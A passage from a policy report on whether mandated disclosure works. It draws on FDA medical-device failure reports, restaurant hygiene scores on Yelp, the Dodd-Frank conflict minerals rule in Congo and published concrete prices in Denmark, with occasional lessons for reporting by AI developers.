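The reports also don't show how often people use a device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 study of catheters that treat irregular heartbeats, warns that its figures therefore cannot rank the catheters by safety. A device with 200 reports from 10,000 operations would be safer than one with 100 reports from 1,000, provided that both makers report equally well. The FDA says that nobody can calculate rates of harm from the database, and incident reports from AI developers will have the same problem.

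Makers often classify a patient's death as an injury or a malfunction, according to MedTech Dive's coverage of a paper by Everhart and colleagues. This makes the count of reported deaths less reliable, even though a death is harder to overlook than a jammed stapler.

Researchers cannot use the number of reported device failures to test whether the reporting duty has made devices safer, because a fall might mean that devices are safer or that companies are reporting less diligently. The register of toxic releases has a similar weakness, but the EPA's air monitors provided a rough outside check on it.

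### Enforcement and the changes of 2025 and 2026

The FDA can act against makers that break the rules, including by seizing products and seeking criminal prosecution. Everhart and colleagues urged it to use these powers, starting with warning letters, and argued that weak enforcement may lead makers to think the agency will tolerate late reports. They also proposed requiring the date the maker was first notified on the electronic form, which would prevent many undated reports.

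They also suggested publishing a list of the makers and devices with the most late reports. The list could be short, since more than half of the late reports came from three companies, and the effect of OSHA's press releases on nearby workplaces gives some reason to think such publicity can work. But a list based only on lateness would also punish companies that had gone back through their records and disclosed failures they hadn't reported.

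The agency has since had fewer people to do this work. In February 2025 the government laid off about 180 staff at the FDA's device centre, though it later reinstated some. Everhart expected the cuts to mainly affect the monitoring of devices already on sale, because industry fees pay for many of the staff who review new ones.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single public platform for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products, and planned to replace MAUDE with it by the end of May. Marty Makary, the surgeon who had complained about the robot reports in 2013, announced it as FDA commissioner. The FDA promised to publish reports in real time and make them easier to search. That should let the public see reports sooner after the FDA receives them, but it doesn't help when a manufacturer sends a report a year late or never sends it.

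A better check would come from people other than the maker. Since 2002 the FDA has run MedSun, a network of hospitals and other clinical sites that report device problems to it directly. The network had over 300 sites as of August 2026 (FDA (2026)). A larger project would use the identifying code already on each device's label. If hospitals and insurers entered the code in patients' records and claims, researchers could follow everyone who received a particular implant and count how many came to harm, without waiting for anyone to file a report. The FDA has been working towards such a national system since 2012, and in 2025 Everhart and colleagues were still recommending that the codes go into patients' records.

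## Finding out who reads the disclosures: consumers and intermediaries

Even a complete and timely register of medical device failures would protect patients only if somebody read it. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who treated restaurant grades as a promising exception, think people rarely read what the law makes companies disclose. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider 2010) found several hundred disclosure mandates in the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois, covering pawnshops, funeral homes, dog breeders and much else. Their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014), argues that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

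### Unread, misunderstood and unused

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a consumer gains from a disclosure only if she reads it, understands it and uses it, and they collect studies in which people fail at each step.

Yannis Bakos and colleagues found that about one online shopper in 1,000 looked at the terms of a purchase before agreeing to them. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, long enough to read fewer than 150 words of a text that averaged more than 2,000. One software company hid an offer of $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody responded until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

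People who do read disclosures often misunderstand them. American lenders have had to state an annual percentage rate since 1968, so that borrowers can compare the cost of loans. More borrowers now know about the rate, but most seem to think it applies to the original loan and not to the shrinking balance. If so, a $1,000 loan at 10 per cent, repaid in equal monthly instalments over a year, would cost $100 in interest, but the true cost is about $55. Clearer explanations help less than one might expect. In one study, researchers wrote to patients and then telephoned them to explain how health plans paid their doctors, with repetition and simple quiz questions. Most patients still could not answer more than half the questions correctly.

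Even people who understand the facts may not act on them. One study found no measurable improvement in credit card interest rates after a 1988 disclosure law. After some states required doctors to tell breast cancer patients about surgery that removes only the tumour, use of that operation rose by 6 to 13 per cent, but the increase lasted only 3 to 12 months.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's strongest argument is that disclosures pile up. They imagine a conscientious man, Chris, who reads every disclosure he is given in a day. A news site's terms of service, another site's privacy policy and a pharmacy's privacy notice together run to more than 6,000 words, or about 20 minutes of reading, and he still has a tow-truck contract, an insurance policy and the papers for refinancing his house to get through. A better form might be easier to understand, but Chris would still need time to read it along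 with all the others. Lawmakers who consider one mandate at a time will tend to overlook this combined burden.

### Which mandates the critique describes

The critique applies very well to contract terms and privacy notices, which are long, differ from company to company, and usually arrive after the customer has decided to buy. Privacy notices also seldom contain a standard figure that a journalist could put in a table. Loan forms do, so the critique applies slightly less well to them, although the borrowers who became more aware of credit terms seem to have been mainly the well-off and well educated.

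The critique applies less to mandates meant to change what companies do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider ask whether disclosure improved the decisions of the people who received it. Ryan Bubb, a law professor who reviewed their book in *TMI?*, notes that its benchmark is "full disclosure", the hope that people facing a complex decision will receive all the information they need. A mandate could fall short of that benchmark and still lead a manager to fix a hazard, as the mine-safety filings seem to have done even though the records were already public.

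They do consider this possibility for hospital report cards, which might improve care even if few patients read them. They reject it mainly because of evidence that doctors avoided very sick patients, but the later improvement at New York's worst-rated hospitals suggests that some hospitals did respond. They also concede that nutrition labels seem relatively successful, though they suspect tastes were changing anyway. In their 2021 law article *Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, Kwoka and DuPey describe the wider research on disclosure laws as "much more mixed, if not outright negative".

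In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for a remedy that would help. This is reasonable even if disclosure sometimes works.

Their article also excludes most securities law, on the grounds that experts are the main users of company accounts. This points to the main reply to their critique, that ordinary people don't need to read a disclosure if an intermediary reads it for them. For example, people who ignore a spreadsheet may notice a ranking based on it. Researchers can test whether this happens.

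### Turning pounds into risk

State governments have acted as intermediaries for the Toxics Release Inventory, with some only passing on the raw figures and others analysing them first. Bae and colleagues used this difference to separate the effect of circulating the data from the effect of interpreting it. Circulating the raw figures reduced the pounds of chemicals released but barely reduced the risk to health, which fell where states analysed the figures.

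The reason is probably that the register reports releases by weight, while neighbours care about danger. If one plant releases 100,000 pounds of a mild solvent and another releases 1,000 pounds of a chemical 500 times as toxic, the first looks a hundred times worse by weight. When each figure is multiplied by its toxicity, the second is five times worse (500,000 against 100,000). Campaigners working from the raw figures would target the wrong plant, and its managers could satisfy them by cutting the less dangerous release. Few residents could work out the full risk for themselves, because it also depends on how the chemical spreads and how many people live nearby.

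This is encouraging evidence that intermediaries help, but the states chose their own approach. A state that pays people to analyse pollution data may also regulate more strictly, which could explain some of the fall in risk. Bui had a similar difficulty with the states that set goals for cutting releases. The state is also an unusual intermediary because it can use its own analysis to decide which plants to inspect, so the public may have played little part.

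### Hygiene scores on Yelp

Restaurants give a clearer test, because an intermediary began publishing their scores on a known date. San Francisco already required restaurants to display their latest hygiene score, out of 100, on the premises. In January 2013 Yelp began showing the scores on restaurants' pages, where people see them before they set out. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2018) worked with Yelp and the city, using difference-in-differences to compare restaurants that scored 70 or less, which the city calls "poor", with the rest. Signs of purchase intent on Yelp fell by 12 per cent for the low-scoring restaurants relative to the others.

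In October 2015 Yelp added a warning to the pages of 151 restaurants with poor scores. In the mobile app, the warning covered the photos and reviews. Purchase intentions fell by a further 9 per cent, even though the scores had been on the pages for more than two years. Dai and Luca found no effect in a placebo test that used a false cutoff of 75 and only restaurants without the warning. Takeaway orders seemed to fall too, but that result was statistically significant in only one of their models.

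The warning may also have led restaurants to improve their hygiene. At the next inspection, restaurants with a poor previous score were 11 to 23 percentage points less likely to score poorly again than similar restaurants had been before the warnings began. This comparison helps account for regression to the mean, but it does not rule out inspectors being reluctant to give a score that would now trigger a warning.

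Makofske (2017), in *The Effect of Information Salience on Product Quality*, studied a similar change in Louisville, Kentucky. The city had published inspection scores on its own website for years before it announced in June 2013 that Yelp would show them. Makofske compared independent restaurants with chains, because diners rely on Yelp much less when they already know the brand. After the announcement, independents lost 12 to 14 per cent fewer points per inspection relative to chains, and their most serious violations fell by 29 to 37 per cent.

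Louisville's inspectors had less room for leniency than those in Los Angeles because each violation carries a fixed deduction, though they could still overlook violations. If chains also cleaned up, the estimate is too low. But the sample includes only restaurants with at least two inspections before the announcement and one after it. If the dirtiest independents closed before that later inspection, their absence from the sample would make the improvement look larger. Neither Yelp study measured illness.

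Yelp's users did not always understand restaurants' hygiene scores. *The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure* reports that showing a good score reduced a restaurant's business relative to restaurants with no score on the site. The paper's experiments suggest that people took a high score to mean the food was healthy and therefore less tasty. Simple explanations of what the score meant reduced the confusion.

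Some consumers overestimate how clean a middling restaurant is. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, asked 1,149 Californians how many restaurants with a given San Francisco score had a high-risk violation. For scores between 71 and 85, respondents' guesses were far too low. A 75 looks respectable, but it is close to the bottom of the range because nearly every restaurant scores at least 71. With accurate beliefs, respondents would have been willing to pay an average of $2.87 less for a meal at the restaurant they visited most. Showing them how the city's scores were distributed reduced that gap by only $0.81. Intermediaries therefore have to explain a figure as well as pass it on, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about misunderstanding still applies to short disclosures.

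Yelp reviews already gave diners some information about hygiene, mainly about problems customers can notice. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, a study of New York restaurants, found that reviews were more informative about food temperature and pests than about the other things inspectors check. Diners cannot see how a kitchen stores raw chicken, so official inspections still add information that reviewers lack.

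### Commercial rankings

The American magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks hospitals for a general audience. Kim and Martin cite a 2009 study by Pope, which found that a hospital's position in the ranking affected how many patients it attracted, even after controlling for its underlying score. By contrast, New York's official report cards brought well-rated hospitals no significant gain in patients.

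But the same finding shows how a ranking can mislead patients. If ten hospitals score between 80 and 81 out of 100, the ranking spreads them over ten places, and patients may treat tenth place as much worse than first. A hospital can also fall in the ranking without getting worse, because other hospitals have improved. Pope's result is about where patients went, so it does not show that hospitals gave better care in response.

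The magazine's college rankings influence applicants in a similar way. Kim and Martin cite research by Luca and Smith in which moving up one place brought a college 1 per cent more applications. That gives colleges a reason to improve, but also to game the figures they supply. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, showed that Columbia's figures contained errors the magazine had missed. The magazine had ranked Columbia joint second in the country, and in its next list it ranked Columbia 18th.

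### Who pays the intermediary

Credit rating agencies are the best-known example of the risk of relying on intermediaries. Companies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, so investors don't have to study every borrower's accounts. The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the 1970s they began charging borrowers instead, so a bank issuing bonds could go to another agency if it didn't like the rating the first was likely to give.

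Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky home loans. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis.

The conflict of interest was one of several causes. The agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and the agencies used the banks' loan data without checking it. Some financial rules also treated highly rated bonds as safe, which gave investors a reason to rely on the rating alone. When thousands of investors rely on the same few agencies, one mistake can affect them all.

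Yelp has a milder version of the same conflict, because it earns most of its money by selling advertising to local businesses. It still extended hygiene scores across the country, although restaurants were unhappy about it, as The Spoon's *Yelp Is Now Listing Restaurant Hygiene Scores and Not Everyone's Thrilled* reports. Yelp also depended on another intermediary, a data company called HDScores that had records on almost 1.2 million restaurants. Each additional company that handles the figures can introduce errors. An intermediary can avoid the conflict by charging readers, but people who cannot pay then lose access. A government or charity can fund free access, but it can also withdraw the money.

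### What intermediaries need

Intermediaries can do little with scanned forms. Ho argues that health departments should release complete, machine-readable inspection records, including each violation, the inspector's identity and the records of restaurants that have closed. Without the closed restaurants, an analyst would see only those that survived, as in Makofske's sample. An analyst who knows which inspector gave each score can adjust for how strict that inspector is. If two inspectors visit similar restaurants, a 90 from one who averages 82 is a better result than a 94 from one who averages 96. Ho also argues that published results should show their uncertainty, for example as the chance that a restaurant would earn an A if an inspector came on another day.

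Comparable data are not enough if the original measure is poor. Ho warns that basing a simple grade on unreliable inspections makes diners more confident than they should be. A ranking could not have corrected for the stapler failures that the FDA kept out of its public database, because the people compiling it would not have known about them. Intermediaries, including outside evaluators of AI models, therefore need access to the underlying records and a way to check them against a source the company does not control.

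Disclosure also depends on readers who can act on it. Kwoka and DuPey list public apathy as a limit on disclosure, alongside poor access and misunderstanding, but people may also ignore information because they have no way to use it. Yelp's users could easily choose another restaurant, while OSHA's press releases reached workers who could not easily leave their jobs. The releases had a detectable effect only where unions were strong.

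## Following effects outside the reporting company: the conflict minerals rule

Hygiene scores and OSHA's press releases described hazards close to the diners and workers who read them. In 2010 Congress used disclosure to address a much more distant harm. It required companies to report where four metals in their products came from, hoping to weaken armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo ("Congo" from here on). Researchers could not tell from the companies' records whether this worked, so they looked at battles, mining and infant deaths in Congo.

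### What companies must report

The conflict minerals rule comes from section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act. Eastern Congo produces gold and the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten. Electronics makers use tantalum in capacitors and tin in solder. In 2007 between 710,000 and 860,000 people in the eastern provinces dug these minerals with simple tools, and armed groups or army units controlled or regularly visited about half the mines, usually to extort money. *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) quotes Barney Frank, a sponsor of the law, as saying it would "cut off funding to people who kill people".

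The SEC issued the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first filed in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what the rule requires in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). A company that files with the SEC and whose products need any of the four metals must ask where the metals came from. If they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, the company must trace them further and report whether they benefited armed groups.

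The rule originally made companies identify products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court held that this violated the companies' right to free speech, so shoppers never got a simple label. SEC staff then said that companies needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, only seven submitted an audit. In 2017 the staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left their tracing work out of their filings.

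### From a filing to a militia

For the filings to reduce violence, a long chain of events had to follow:

1. A company asks its suppliers, who ask theirs, until someone names the smelter that processed the metal.
2. An outside programme audits the smelter, and the company drops suppliers whose smelters fail.
3. To pass, the smelter buys ore in tagged bags from mines that inspectors have found free of armed groups.
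4. Armed groups lose their income from the other mines.
5. With less money, they fight less.

Congress expected customers and investors to apply the initial pressure. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, points out that few researchers had tested whether such disclosures pressure companies.

GAO studied a random sample of 100 filings from 2023, which gives estimates accurate to within about 10 percentage points. About 95 per cent of companies surveyed their suppliers, but 43 per cent reported incomplete or inaccurate answers. Of the companies that then tried to trace their metals, 62 per cent could not determine whether they came from Congo or its neighbours. Only 15 per cent could say whether the metals had financed armed groups, and all of those companies said the metals had not. A reader comparing two phone makers' filings would therefore learn very little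 about which did more harm.

Smelters are the best place to check where minerals come from, because relatively few of them process the world's supply. About 79 per cent of companies used data from smelter audits. But smelters consider their sources commercially sensitive, so auditors may tell companies only whether a source is high-risk or low-risk. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that the rule does not apply to many of their customers.

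Smugglers can also get illicit ore into the tagging schemes. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had tagged minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups. Gold is even harder to trace, because miners can separate it from the rock on site and a small amount is worth a lot. Parker and colleagues cite estimates that smugglers handled about 98 per cent of eastern Congo's gold both before and after the law.

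Even a complete loss of mineral income might not have stopped the fighting. Armed groups also tax households, run roadblocks and kidnap people for ransom. United Nations experts reported in 2022 that one rebel group, M23, was making about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single border crossing. Experts told GAO that minerals help sustain the conflict, but its root causes are land disputes, ethnic tensions, weak government and interference by neighbouring countries.

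### Why buyers left

Many companies stopped buying Congolese minerals, although the law did not forbid it. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) explain in *More legislation, more violence?* that tracing the minerals was expensive and uncertain, and that companies that got it wrong risked public shaming. Congo supplied only a tiny share of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, and about 15 per cent of its tantalum ore, so companies could buy elsewhere.

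Suppose a phone maker spends $1 million a year on tantalum, including $150,000 on metal from Congo. If other suppliers charge 10 per cent more, leaving Congo costs $15,000 a year. Tracing the Congolese metal to individual mines might cost $100,000 and still leave some risk that a militia was taxing one of them. Leaving saves the company money and makes its next report easier to write.

Most of the withdrawal happened before any company had filed a report. President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining (small-scale digging by hand) in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. By the time the ban ended, two industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, Dell and Nokia, had announced that they would buy only from smelters that could prove their minerals did not fund the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin,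 then stopped buying there. Some Chinese companies kept buying, at a large discount.

Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell sharply. Some of that trade could have moved into smuggling, but satellite images also showed forest clearance slowing around these mines and not around gold mines, which suggests that mining itself declined. These buyers left the region they would have had to report on, but they still had a duty to file, unlike the small companies that left the OTC Bulletin Board.

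### Infant deaths near the mines

Parker and colleagues used a 2013–14 household survey in which mothers in eastern Congo gave the dates of their children's births and deaths. They looked at villages within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in the zone that buyers were avoiding. They compared the change in infant deaths there with the change in villages in the same zone but farther from these mines, and in villages near similar mines outside the zone. Infant deaths in all three groups of villages had followed similar trends before the law.

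Researchers estimate that the law raised infant deaths near the targeted mines from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. As a placebo test, they looked at gold mines, where trade had continued, and found no rise in deaths nearby. Deaths did rise near targeted mines that no armed group had controlled, so the resulting boycott also hurt communities that had not been financing militias. Mothers seem to have obtained fewer health goods, such as bed nets against malaria, probably because they had less money.

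The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The sample contains 7,697 infants, of whom about 550 died, and only some of the infants lived near the targeted mines. The survey also moved each village's recorded position by up to 10 kilometres to protect privacy. But even a much smaller increase in infant deaths would be serious. Parker and colleagues estimate that the law would have had to prevent 116 violent incidents near a village during a baby's first year to offset the extra deaths, and only 29 infants in the sample lived anywhere with that much violence.

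### Did the violence fall?

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) was the first statistical study of violence after the law. It compared the territories that the law mainly affected with others in eastern Congo, up to 2012, and found more looting of civilians and more battles around gold mines. Parker and Vadheim argue that an armed group living off a mine has reason to let the miners keep working, and that when tin and tantalum stopped bringing in money, some groups robbed civilians instead and others fought over gold.

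Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with more than three times as many mines, 2,282 in all, and data up to 2015. Before the law, a targeted territory had a 12.7 per cent chance of at least one battle in a given month. They estimated that the law added 1.2 percentage points for every ten gold mines, and the average targeted territory had 46.8:

4.68 × 1.2 ≈ 5.6 percentage points, and 5.6 ÷ 12.7 ≈ 44 per cent

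On the same basis, looting rose by 51 per cent and violence against civilians by 28 per cent. In territories without gold mines, none of the three rose significantly.

These studies compare parts of one country, so fighting that spread into the comparison territories would hide some of the harm. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem 2023) therefore compares Congo and all its neighbours with countries the law did not cover. It finds no reduction in conflict across the region and more harm within Congo than earlier studies had suggested. According to GAO's summary of the study, the probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled through 2016, and the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell. Bloem suggests that men who lost mining income had more reason to join armed groups.

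In all these estimates, a rebellion that mainly affected targeted territories could look like an effect of the law. M23 captured the capital of North Kivu, one of the targeted provinces, in 2012, and the US State Department thinks the group would fail without support from Rwanda. The concentration of violence around gold is better evidence of the law's effect than the overall rise, because a law that disrupted trade in the other three minerals should have made gold more attractive to armed groups.

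### GAO's findings and the SEC's objections

In an October 2024 report, GAO extended the analysis to the end of 2022. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced the number of violent events or how often territories experienced any. In targeted territories with an average number of gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month was 69 per cent higher, a sign that violence had spread around informal gold mining. GAO found no similar spread around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. A separate analysis found that the rule had probably not changed violence in eight neighbouring countries.

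The SEC objected that GAO was blaming the disclosure rule for the effects of the law behind it. GAO had counted effects from July 2010, when the law passed, although companies filed nothing until 2014. GAO replied that companies and governments had started reacting at once, in anticipation of the rule.

Both have a point. The boycott was a response to the upcoming reporting requirement, so an evaluation that ignored it would miss the largest consequence. But GAO's figures cannot show what effect the reports themselves had. In *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) found no jump in violence in 2014, when companies began filing, which suggests the harm came from buyers leaving before then. Rockmore and colleagues also worked on the GAO report, so their paper does not independently confirm it.

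The SEC also called the statistics flawed and said that GAO had wrongly inferred causation. GAO responded by adjusting its model and describing the rule as "associated with" the spread of violence, though it kept its overall findings. Another objection concerned the conflict data, which rely on news reports and local monitors. A monitoring group set up in 2017 was the only source for 6 per cent of recorded events in eastern Congo that year and 38 per cent in 2018. Better reporting can make violence appear to rise, just as it can make medical devices look more dangerous. When GAO removed the events that only this group had reported, the result for gold mines barely changed.

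### Evidence of benefit

The SEC complained that GAO had ignored more favourable research, mainly *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024) by Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues. They found that companies sourced more responsibly when their filings attracted more public attention, and that demand rose for metal from certified smelters. This is evidence that the early steps in the chain worked to some extent.

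They also found that violence fell in territories with tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, though it rose in territories with gold mines. But they treated 2014 as the start of the policy and used data from 2010 to 2019, so their baseline years came after the law had passed and buyers had begun to leave. If the boycott made those years unusually violent, a return to normal would look like a benefit of the filings.

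Other evidence points to some improvement at mines for these three metals. In a 2017 cable, the State Department said that tracing schemes had led to reforms that reduced armed groups' presence there. GAO cites a 2020 report in which households near such schemes described less interference by undisciplined soldiers. The gains may not have lasted everywhere. United Nations experts reported in December 2023 that checks on these minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups were widely interfering with mining.

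### When leaving is cheaper than improving

An electronics company could respond to the conflict minerals rule by removing Congo from its supply chain without making any mine safer, whereas a restaurant owner with a C hygiene grade has to clean the kitchen or lose customers. The closest parallel among the earlier cases is the surgeon who turns away the sickest patients. In both cases, the published record can improve while people who do not appear in it are harmed.

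A study of only the companies that filed would have missed what happened in mining villages. Evaluators therefore need to ask where the harm is and who loses if the disclosing company withdraws. They also need to start measuring effects from when companies first learn of the duty to disclose.

The Congolese case is extreme in some ways, because the harm lay many steps from the companies that had to report, in a war with many causes. Experts told GAO that they would not expect the rule alone to reduce violence much. But companies can have an incentive to leave wherever a mandate attaches a cost or stigma to dealing with people they can easily replace. Shared checks, such as the smelter audits, probably help by making it cheaper for a company to stay.

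### The rule in 2026

The rule was still in force in mid-2026. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reports that companies had to file their reports for 2025 by 1 June and that the SEC staff's lenient approach to enforcement continued. Filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,017 in 2023. The explanations GAO heard included mergers and a belief that the SEC would not punish companies that failed to file.

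A bill to repeal the duty, *HR 7085* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), went on the House calendar in March 2026. The law also lets the president order a revision or a waiver of up to two years on national security grounds, and in June the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked for one. They argued that the rule had helped drive American and allied companies out of central Africa and left the region's minerals to China.

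The research supports their complaint that companies withdrew, though the evidence is strongest for the first few years. It does not show that ending the rule would undo the damage, and Bloem's supplementary analysis suggests that suspending enforcement is unlikely to reduce conflict in Congo.

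## Allowing for few competitors: what rivals do with disclosed information

Where a few companies sell to everyone, as in frontier AI, rivals may read mandated disclosures more closely than anyone else, because each company's profit depends on what the others do. A builder looks up concrete prices when it needs concrete, but a concrete maker has reason to study every rival's prices as soon as they are published. A government that publishes prices to help builders may therefore help concrete makers more, as seems to have happened in Denmark in the 1990s.

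### Concrete prices in Denmark

Ready-mixed concrete keeps for only about two hours in the lorry, so plants rarely deliver it more than 20 miles away, and usually fewer than five plants can serve a building site. Two companies, Unicon and 4K, dominated the Danish market. Their list prices were almost identical in each region, but they gave customers individual, confidential discounts. Discounts in the industry averaged 25 to 31 per cent.

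A 1990 law required the Danish competition authority to promote competition through "the largest possible transparency". The authority suspected that builders paid too much because they could not compare real prices. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two standard grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. About once a quarter it would publish each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices.

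Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that prices then rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, when inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. The authority released its first figures, for January 1994, that April, and the April figures in early July. At four plants around Aarhus, Denmark, prices changed little between January and April, then jumped by 20 to 25 per cent by July and stayed there. By the end, the largest discounts had gone and the plants' prices differed from their average by only 2 to 4 per cent, down from as much as 30 per cent.

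A building boom could also raise prices, and construction was recovering from a recession. Concrete output grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41 per cent of their capacity and lorries about 62 per cent of theirs, so a shortage of capacity in 1994 is unlikely. Costs don't explain the rise either, since wages and energy prices barely moved and cement got cheaper. The prices of the two published grades also rose more than the average price of all concrete, which a boom should have pushed up as well.

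The regional pattern supports Albaek and colleagues' view that publication caused the price increases. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published plants had nearly the whole market. They rose less around Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were so far apart that they may have had no close rival to watch.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The authority refused to share its prices from before 1994, and the researchers had no prices from regions where it published nothing. The authority itself found that list and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had risen, and it stopped publishing in December 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways that concluded rates for carrying grain rose after Congress made the railways disclose the terms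 of individual contracts.

### Why a published discount is harder to give

Economists explain such cases with a model of tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) gives a general version. In a simple case, three sellers charge the monopoly price and split a monthly profit of 30, so each gets 10. If one secretly undercuts the others, it takes the whole 30 each month until they find out, T months later. All three then cut their prices so far that none of them makes a profit again.

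Sellers value future profit less than present profit. The discount factor, δ, is what a profit of 1 due next month is worth today. The two choices are then worth:

- keeping the price high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − δ)
- undercutting: 30 + 30δ + … + 30δ^(T−1) = 30 × (1 − δ^T) ÷ (1 − δ)

Restraint pays if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67

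If δ is 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100. A price cut is worth about 141 if rivals take six months to notice it, so someone will cheat (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, below the 0.67 needed for collusion to hold). If rivals notice after one month, the cut is worth only 30, so nobody will cheat (0.9¹ = 0.90, above 0.67). A government that shortens the delay from six months to one can therefore make collusion stable.

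With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. For N sellers, restraint is at least as profitable as cheating when δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/N, and the table shows whether this holds when δ is 0.9.

| Sellers | Threshold | Rivals notice after six months (0.53) | After three months (0.73) | After one month (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.67 | No | Yes | Yes |
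| 5 | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
| 20 | 0.95 | No | No | No |

The Danish figures came out about three months late. In this example, that is soon enough for three sellers to keep prices high, but not for five. The example exaggerates how much a few months matter, though, because a δ of 0.9 describes a very impatient company. With δ at 0.99, three sellers could keep prices high even if a price cut took 40 months to discover. The model is better at predicting which way publication pushes prices than whether sellers in a particular market will collude.

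The concrete makers could have shared prices through their trade association, but the association told the researchers that members did not report their prices to it. Albaek and colleagues point out that a member with a reason to give secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them. The authority took the prices from invoices, so it gave the companies figures they could trust, at public expense.

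Publication also helps buyers find the cheapest seller, which has two opposing effects on collusion. Undercutting the collusive price wins more customers, so sellers are more tempted to do it. But once collusion breaks down, well-informed buyers make the price war fiercer, so sellers have more reason to avoid one. Overgaard and Møllgaard conclude that theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

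### When published prices helped buyers

German drivers gained from a similar policy. Since 2013 every filling station has had to report its price changes in real time to a central database that supplies apps and websites. The economist Montag reports that prices fell by about 2 per cent for diesel and 3 per cent for petrol relative to France, which had no such rule. That is a large change for the stations, because most of the price is tax and crude oil and their margins were only around 10 cents.

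Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, find that prices fall more where buyers knew little beforehand, where there are many sellers and where a campaign publicises the data. Diesel prices fell less than petrol prices, probably because diesel drivers, who cover about twice the distance, already watched prices more closely. Prices fell further when local radio stations broadcast them. The German sellers learned little from the disclosure because they already knew each other's prices well, as the competition authority had found. Danish sellers learned a great deal because the discounts there had been secret.

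Israeli supermarkets show that prices can fall after mandated disclosure even in a concentrated market. *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2023) studies a rule that made supermarket chains post all their in-store prices online from May 2015. The five chains in the study had 63 per cent of supermarket sales in 2011. In a 2019 draft, Ater and Rigbi estimated that prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent relative to four comparison groups, one of which was the same products in small grocery shops exempt from the rule.

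Few Israeli shoppers used the price-comparison websites that sprang up. Journalists acted as intermediaries by using the data to run price surveys, and discount chains, which wanted shoppers to see the results, quoted the surveys in their advertisements. In the Danish market, the two dominant companies had the highest list prices and the largest secret discounts, so neither had much to gain from advertising its prices.

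In 2012, Chile began requiring filling stations to post their prices on a government website. The government added regions month by month, so Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could compare areas already on the site with areas not yet added. Stations' margins rose by 9 per cent on average. They rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched for prices most, which tended to be richer areas. Luco measured searches from the locations of people using a smartphone app, which misses anyone who went straight to the website. The pattern still fits the German evidence that the effect of disclosure depends on whether buyers use the figures.

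These effects can take years to appear. In Perth, Australia, stations had to tell the authorities their prices a day in advance. According to research by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos that Luco cites, the stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate through the system. An evaluation after two or three years would have missed this.

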